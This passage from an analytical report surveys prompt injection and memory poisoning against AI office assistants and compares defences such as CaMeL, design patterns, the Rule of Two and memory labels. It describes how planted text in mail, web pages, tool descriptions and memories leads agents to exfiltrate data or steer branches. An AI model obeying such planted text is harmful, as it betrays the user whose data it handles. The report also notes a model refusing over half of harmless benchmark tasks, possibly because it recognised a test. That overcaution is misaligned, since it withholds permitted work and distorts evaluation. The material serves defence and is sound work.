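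All these scans could also miss a lot. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, and a website can show planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they searched for known phrases and would have missed many disguised or non-English texts. Most importantly, a scan of the public web doesn't cover private mailboxes and shared folders, which hold most of what the office assistant reads.

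### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

The best field evidence on memory poisoning involves ordinary companies trying to advertise. Microsoft (2026) described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This text reaches the model as the visitor's own message rather than as a tool result, so training the model to distrust tool results doesn't help.

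Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different texts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. One of the companies sold security products. A free software package generates the buttons, and its promoters advertise it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

The study shows that real businesses try to write to the memory of strangers' assistants, but not how often they succeed. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed, how many people clicked, or how many memories changed, and its example of a finance chief who spends millions on a planted recommendation is hypothetical. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. However, the researchers counted only links that passed through email, while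 most visitors would meet such a button on a website, so the true number of companies could be much higher than 31.

OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the number of companies involved higher, at over 50. That figure seems to be a count of the texts rather than of the companies that wrote them.

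### A fivefold rise in detections

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) contains the most dramatic trend, a roughly fivefold rise in detections of "longer malicious payloads" between March and May 2026. In May, these detections approached 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point infers that indirect injection is growing, because text planted in documents tends to be longer than text typed into a chat. That is a reasonable guess, but users can also paste in long jailbreaks. The report's public summary doesn't give the number of prompts or customers, or specify whether the count or the share of detections rose fivefold. If it was the count, new customers could account for part of the rise.

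Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a page promoting the report, puts the finding under the heading "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The heading presents an inference from length as a count of injections.

Even a real increase in hostile text needn't mean more harm. Suppose a security company checks a million prompts a month. In April it updates its filter to recognise longer attacks. The new filter catches a larger share of hostile texts, but it also flags more harmless material, such as security newsletters that quote examples. Meanwhile, attackers start sending twice as many hostile texts. Each one that gets past the filter has a 0.5% chance of causing an unauthorised call, so the expected number of such calls rises only if more hostile texts get through.

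| | March | May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hostile texts among them | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Hostile texts the filter catches | 1,600 (40%) | 6,400 (80%) |
| Harmless texts it flags by mistake | 400 | 3,600 |
| Total detections | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostile texts that get through | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Unauthorised calls | 12 | 8 |

In this invented example, detections rise fivefold, from 0.2% of prompts to 1%, while harm falls by a third. Nothing suggests that this happened at Check Point, but the example shows that its figure is compatible with either more harm or less. Conversely, if an attacker found a wording that the filter missed, unauthorised calls would increase but the detection count would not.

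### Research technique or routine attack?

IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations still come from security researchers. Its source for this is one practitioner, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who thinks organisations have some time to prepare. The other practitioners in the article mostly describe who is exposed and what attackers might do later.

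Several security companies take the opposite view of prompt injection in general. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "weaponizing" it on the web, and Check Point describes its data as consistent with indirect injection becoming "a routine attack path". These companies sell protection against the attacks they count, so they have a commercial reason to choose the more worrying interpretation. Google has a reason to prefer the calmer one, since people who fear prompt injection may not connect Gemini to their mail. These incentives don't make the data wrong, but they are a good reason to check the counts before relying on the headlines.

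Kasabji and the vendors disagree less than they seem to, because Kasabji is talking about memory and the vendors mostly about any planted text. The vendors have a fair case about attempts. Check Point Research also reports on phishing campaigns that hide text in emails to get them past AI-powered filters, and the scam advertisement had a similar purpose. These attackers want to make money and have evidently decided that injection is worth trying. But they are mostly trying to influence how a model judges the attackers' own material, which is very different from using someone's assistant to read her mail.

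For intrusions through connected assistants, Kasabji's view fits the public record better. All the thefts through ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini described earlier were demonstrations. The 31 companies Microsoft identified are the main exception to his claim about memory, if marketers count as attackers. They probably should count, because a visitor who asks for a summary hasn't agreed to a lasting change in what her assistant recommends. The stakes are usually lower than in a theft, although some of the companies gave health or financial advice.

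Reports of attacks "using AI" can make intrusions through connected language models look better documented than they are. Check Point's press material highlights a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one operator used Claude Code to break in and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The breach was serious, but the operator used the models as hacking tools, so it is not evidence that anyone planted text for the agencies' own assistants to read.

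### Why the record is incomplete

A successful injection may leave little evidence, because an injected call looks like normal use in the mail service's log. Kasabji similarly writes that with poisoned memories there may be "no malware, stolen credentials or compromised account" for security software to detect. When such a memory takes effect weeks later, the employee may conclude that the assistant made a mistake and so not report a break-in.

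Vendors can also fix a flaw without telling the public. When the product runs on the vendor's own servers, customers have no update to install, so the fix works without their knowing about it. The vendor can pay the finder through a reward programme, such as the one Google runs for AI flaws, and publish no advisory. Microsoft has said that some reported behaviours no longer occur, but it gave no dates and didn't identify the flaws. Many cases are public because the researchers who found them chose to write about them. This partly explains why most recorded cases come from researchers, and it weakens the inference that criminals aren't quietly doing the same things.

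The law requires companies to disclose only some of these intrusions. Meta's figures are available because it had to file breach notices with US states, and those notices concern personal data. If planted text made an assistant recommend the wrong supplier or delete next week's meetings, the company affected would probably have no similar duty to report it.

Measuring how often models follow planted text in ordinary use would require seeing both the text and the tool calls it causes. A company that scans the web can find the text but can't see the agents that read it, while a mail service receives the calls without the text that caused them. The provider of a hosted assistant is better placed, because its systems handle both the context and the tool calls. It could report how many sessions contained planted text and in how many of those the assistant made the call specified in the text. Google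 and Microsoft both run such assistants, but neither company's report on planted text includes that figure.

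## Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

A designer can limit what a deceived model is able to do without knowing how often attackers will try or which text will deceive it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this goal while it depends on current language models. An agent with a narrower job can meet it if ordinary code around the model prevents dangerous calls.

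### How CaMeL separates the plan from the mail

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL's parts fit together. Suppose the employee again asks the office assistant to find the supplier's message and add the proposed meeting to her calendar.

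1. A planning model receives her request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software in the harness, runs the program. It searches the mailbox and stores the results under a name, without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns the kind of value that the program specifies, here a date and time.
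4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the meeting time still counts as coming from the mail.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

For this request, the program might look like this:

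```python
messages = search_mail("supplier meeting")
when = reader("When is the proposed meeting?", messages, DateTime)
create_event("Meeting with supplier", when)
```

If the supplier's message contains an instruction to send the price list to a stranger, the second model may well try to follow it. But that model can only return a date, and no line of the program sends mail. Security engineers call this property *control-flow integrity*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the agent within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information.

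### A permitted call and a blocked one

The call that creates the calendar entry goes through. The entry's time came from someone else's message, but a sensible policy allows that because the entry appears only in the employee's own calendar and the worst outcome is that the time is wrong.

Next she asks the assistant to send the price list to whatever address the supplier gave in his latest message. This time the plan has to include sending mail:

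```python
message = latest_mail("supplier")
address = reader("Which address does he give?", message, EmailAddress)
price_list = open_file("price list")
send_mail(address, attachment=price_list)
```

Control-flow integrity isn't enough here, because planted text can make the second model return a stranger's address, and the program will then send the file there without departing from the plan. The labels show that the address came from the mail and that only the company's staff may read the price list, so a policy against sending restricted files to addresses taken from untrusted text blocks the call. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar example, in which a plan takes a colleague's address from a chat channel and the policy forbids messages to recipients whose addresses come from untrusted sources.

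The policy would also deny the call if the address were genuine, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The employee can type the address herself to have the file sent, or the harness can show her the address and the file and prompt her for approval. Either way, the protection adds some effort to a legitimate request.

### What CaMeL does not cover

Planted text can still change the data in a permitted call. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her manager, a calendar entry planted by an attacker can't redirect the email, but it can alter the text. It can also falsify a summary she reads.

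If the plan contains a choice, the text can influence which branch runs. For example, a plan might send a contract if the supplier has accepted the terms in his message and a reminder if he hasn't. Researchers call the abuse of such choices *branch steering*. The attacker can't add a branch, so the damage depends on how harmful the existing ones are.

CaMeL also depends on trustworthy input to the planning model. That input includes tool descriptions, so the random-fact server that rewrote its description in Invariant Labs' demonstration could have influenced the plan directly. Saved memories would have the same effect if the harness gave them to the planning model as facts about the user.

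*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of how information flows through agents, found that CaMeL's interpreter also fails to label some values that depend on untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "not urgent" and changes it only if a message says the matter is urgent. If the message doesn't, the interpreter skips the line that would have attached the label, so the variable counts as trusted even though its value depended on the message. There is no proof that CaMeL's labels catch every such dependence, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

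CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a whole plan before any tool runs, whereas CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, when the program reaches it. In their example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the end, after a long and resource-intensive analysis. CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule that something must happen later, such as that the agent must eventually close or escalate each incident ticket. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and searches them for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

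### CaMeL with several agents

In many products, one agent delegates tasks to specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. They asked a main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One specialist agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and another sent messages. The main agent's planner never saw the planted text, but its program pasted the summary into the request for the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

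The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that it can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, with 949 attacks for each combination of model and set-up. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

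| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The researchers had switched off all policies on data, so the results come from the separation of plan and data alone. The zero for unprotected GPT-5.5 is due more to the weakness of the benchmark's attacks than to the model's resistance, since attacks succeeded against every model tested in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

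### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard normally looks at the screen before every action, which CaMeL forbids its planner to do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) worked within this restriction by having the planner write a program with branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined model describes the screen, a second one answers a yes-or-no question about the description, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

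Planted text could no longer introduce new actions, but an attacker could still steer the agent into a branch already in its plan, which is called branch steering. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped this for simple advertisements but not for more elaborate ones. A second attack, which altered the pixels of an advertisement, succeeded even when an independent model checked the result. Policies are also hard to write for such agents, because a call to click at certain coordinates doesn't show whether the click will delete a file or close a window.

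### Six simpler patterns

CaMeL, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give as an example of their fifth design pattern, takes a lot of engineering. A small team could build some of their other patterns in a few days.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
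| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles values that it can't see, and a model without tools reads the data | Change the values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which then runs on the data | Change the values |
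| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Plant text in the retrieved data |

Map-reduce suits a task like collecting this month's invoices for the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a hostile file included, as they could with a fake invoice, but the file can't make the assistant collect other files.

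The patterns protect less when the permitted actions are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies files and has committed to using only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for the same problem. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

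- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all of them should not work unsupervised. It requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The office assistant has all three properties. Its developer could drop A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless the employee has checked the draft. Dropping B would mean removing its access to the mailbox. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

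The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on the developer knowing what counts as sensitive. A reviewer might have concluded that Cline's bot lacked B, because the bot could reach the publishing credentials only through the shared cache.

The rule applies only "in one session", which is a weakness for any assistant with persistent memory. On Monday, the office assistant could read a supplier's document in a session where it can't send anything, and save a false claim to memory. On Tuesday, in a new session with no outside documents, that claim could influence the mail it sends. Both sessions satisfy the rule. To close the gap, the developer has to treat a saved memory as untrustworthy input unless the harness can show where it came from.

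### Narrow permissions and checks at the destination

Least privilege for agents means limiting permissions to what the task needs, as well as to what the program needs. A harness can get part of the benefit of Hardy's capabilities, without tracking labels, by disabling every tool the current task doesn't need. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, lists research systems that take similar approaches. Progent lets developers write rules for which tools an agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs each extension in a separate environment.

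These measures all run in or around the harness, so a flaw there can defeat them, as happened with the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome. The receiving system can add checks that don't depend on the harness. For example, a mail service could hold any message that sends an attachment to a new outside address until the employee confirms it on her phone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that security teams verify whom an agent is acting for, and asking the employee to confirm is one way to do that.

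The Instagram takeovers show how differently these measures perform when the attacker is the user.

| Measure | Effect on the takeovers |
| --- | --- |
| Separating the plan from untrusted data | None, because the plan would have come from the attacker's own request |
| A fixed list of actions | None, because password resets would have been on the list |
| Narrower permissions | Fewer or less valuable accounts lost |
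| Rule of Two | Approval or a reliable check before each reset |
| Human approval | Effective if the reviewer saw both the new address and the registered one |
| Comparing the addresses, in a policy or in the account system | Would have stopped the resets |

Meta published its rule five months before it announced the support assistant's rollout. The assistant took text from strangers, had access to the account system and could reset passwords, so on a plain reading the rule required supervision or reliable validation. Meta may have believed that the faulty check provided that validation. In that case the rule was right about where a check was needed, but only testing the code would have revealed that the check didn't work.

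Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar case, a furniture shop's chatbot that can return orders. They recommend asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to act, or limiting the model to that customer's data for the whole session. Both measures rely on the customer being able to log in, which people who need account recovery can't do.

### When human approval works

Several of these designs fall back on asking the user. This works well when such questions are rare, the action matters, and the prompt shows what the user needs to judge it. If the office assistant asks, "Send the price list to this address, which you have never written to?", the employee can answer correctly in a few seconds because she knows what she wanted, which no policy can specify. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that people who have just asked for an email won't mind reviewing it on a desktop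 screen. Reviewing is considerably harder with a voice assistant.

Frequent approval requests use up a user's attention. Suppose the assistant asks for approval 50 times each working day and one request a year is hostile. The user will approve about 12,500 harmless requests for every hostile one and will learn from experience that the right answer is always yes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a significant body of research shows that the value of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time.

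Even a rare approval prompt fails if users can't tell what they are approving. Most office workers wouldn't understand a request to run a shell command. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, says that the person who approves an action needs competence in the task, the relevant information and enough time. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden in an email with invisible characters. The approval also has to come from the user, and in Weizman's attack on Claude Dispatch a browser extension clicked the approval buttons.

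Companies can measure whether human approval is working. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. It also describes a *habituation test*, in which the company inserts proposals with important errors, blocks any resulting actions, and counts how many of these proposals reviewers catch. If people approve nearly everything within a second, the agent is in practice working without human review, even if company policy requires it.

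Asking a person for approval less often helps most. One way to do this is to let the agent take reversible actions with limited consequences on its own, while a person watches and can stop it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls this "bounded autonomy". For example, an AI office assistant might move calendar entries freely but ask before it writes to a new address.

Labels like CaMeL's, which record the source of each value, can also help an agent decide when to ask the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) criticises current products, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, for making that decision with imperfect rules that can miss cases where a person was needed. An agent with labels can ask only when a call would break a policy, and can look for a plan that breaks none. The study therefore counts how many tasks an agent completes without any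 violation, and so without any approval. By that measure, a strict design can automate more than an ordinary agent that keeps interrupting the user.

### Labels, quarantine and expiry for memory

The most direct protection against planted memories is for the harness to store each memory with its session, its source and a label that the model can't change. When the office assistant later files a signed contract, the outside address would still be recorded as coming only from the supplier's document, and a policy could block the assistant from sending anything there. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose the same principle for agents, that crossing a boundary should never make information more trusted. They add that, for this reason, an agent that keeps its conversation history needs special care.

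Such labels would also help against attacks that get past checks made when a note is saved. In one example from Gao and colleagues, an attacker mentions in separate conversations that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and what its address is. Each statement is harmless, so a checker has to accept them all or start rejecting ordinary information. In another example, an instruction to copy someone in on the end-of-month financial report does nothing until that report is due. With labels, the address would still count as untrusted when the agent tried to use it, no matter how many notes the agent had combined or how long it had waited.

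Labelling a note accurately is the difficult part. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads both the employee's words and the supplier's document before writing the note, so the harness can't determine which of them the note came from. The safe rule is to label a note untrusted if any untrusted text was in the context. But the assistant reads mail in most sessions, so most of the employee's own preferences would also be labelled untrusted. A design like CaMeL's avoids this because the interpreter handles the employee's words and the supplier's separately.

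*Quarantine* means keeping doubtful memories apart until someone confirms them. The assistant could mention a quarantined note, with its source, but not act on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a case where this would help. An email claims that a colleague has a new address, the assistant remembers it, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Rejecting all such notes would lose true ones, since colleagues do change addresses, but asking the user once would settle the matter. The question has to show the claim and its source, because in Rehberger's attack on Gemini, an unrelated "yes" from the user was enough to make it save the planted memory.

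*Expiry* limits how long a planted claim has to take effect. Suppose requests that involve a signed contract come at random, on average every 21 days. The probability that at least one comes within $T$ days is

$$1 - e^{-T/21},$$

which is 28% for a memory that lasts a week and 76% for one that lasts 30 days. Short expiry therefore helps, but the assistant would also forget that the employee prefers meetings before noon. Renewing a memory each time the assistant uses it would preserve the preference, and would preserve a planted claim that comes up often. It makes more sense to expire only the memories that she hasn't confirmed.

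Few studies have measured how much such protections reduce an agent's usefulness. Torres and colleagues tested five kinds of agent with four models. Without protection, about 98% of their planted claims got into memory, and about 60% later took effect. Their defence combines a policy on what to save, which has three levels of strictness, with an optional screen that removes suspicious memories when the agent retrieves them. They report that successful attacks fell dramatically with minimal loss of usefulness, although they measured usefulness with their own test suite. One of the filters that Sunil and colleagues tried blocked every attack, but it did so by rejecting every memory. These defences filter memories by content, so the results don't show how much strict labels or quarantine would reduce usefulness.

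### The price in usefulness

The main objection to strict separation is that it limits an agent's ability to adapt, which is why people want agents in the first place. An agent that must settle on a plan before it reads anything can't follow up on what it finds. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever the finance team's latest message requests, a CaMeL planner can't plan the task because it doesn't see the message.

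The measurements support the objection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed a step the plan didn't include. Sometimes a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the system used it in the fixed plan without detecting the mismatch.

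The loss is larger for agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With Claude reading the screen, the protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. Achieving 57% in practice would require someone to tell which attempt worked. They also report that protection improved a small open model's results by 19%, but this compares the protected model's best of three attempts with the unprotected score. On first attempts, the protected model completed 51 tasks, fewer than the 60 it had completed without protection.

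One reply is that these designs reduce performance less as models get better at planning. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered performance by 13.4 points instead of 21.6, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 0.85. The trend isn't entirely consistent, and Fable 5 is hard to judge on the AgentDojo tasks because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless ones, perhaps because it recognised a security test. CaMeL needs modest extra computation, using 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent in the screen tests. A version built on Microsoft's FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step without showing it the tool results, used 29.6 times as many.

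Another reply is that many tasks don't need the flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on what a message contains, so a fixed plan would sacrifice little. This is plausible for scheduling a meeting or announcing a holiday, but less convincing for one of their examples, replying to an email with whatever information the sender wants, because a stranger's message then determines what the assistant looks up. They offer no measurements, and the industrial tasks suggest their estimate is somewhat optimistic.

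None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5, so adding CaMeL lowers task completion by 13 points with no security gain that the test can measure. CaMeL may still be useful, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks and an attacker will try others. Its control-flow integrity also holds for text that nobody has written yet, as far as the interpreter enforces it correctly. Whether that protection justifies the lost tasks depends on what the agent can reach. It probably does for an assistant that can send anything in a company's mailbox, but probably not for one that searches public web pages and can change nothing.

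Developers also don't have to make the same choice for every request. A harness could run ordinary requests under a fixed plan and, when the plan falls short, have the planner propose an extension for the employee to approve. Foerster and colleagues point out that a person can inspect an explicit plan before it runs, which is hard with an agent that decides each step as it goes. The planner would have to propose the extension without having read the mail, or planted text could influence it. That isn't possible for the finance team's message, because the message is the instruction, so the employee would have to read it herself before letting the assistant act on it.
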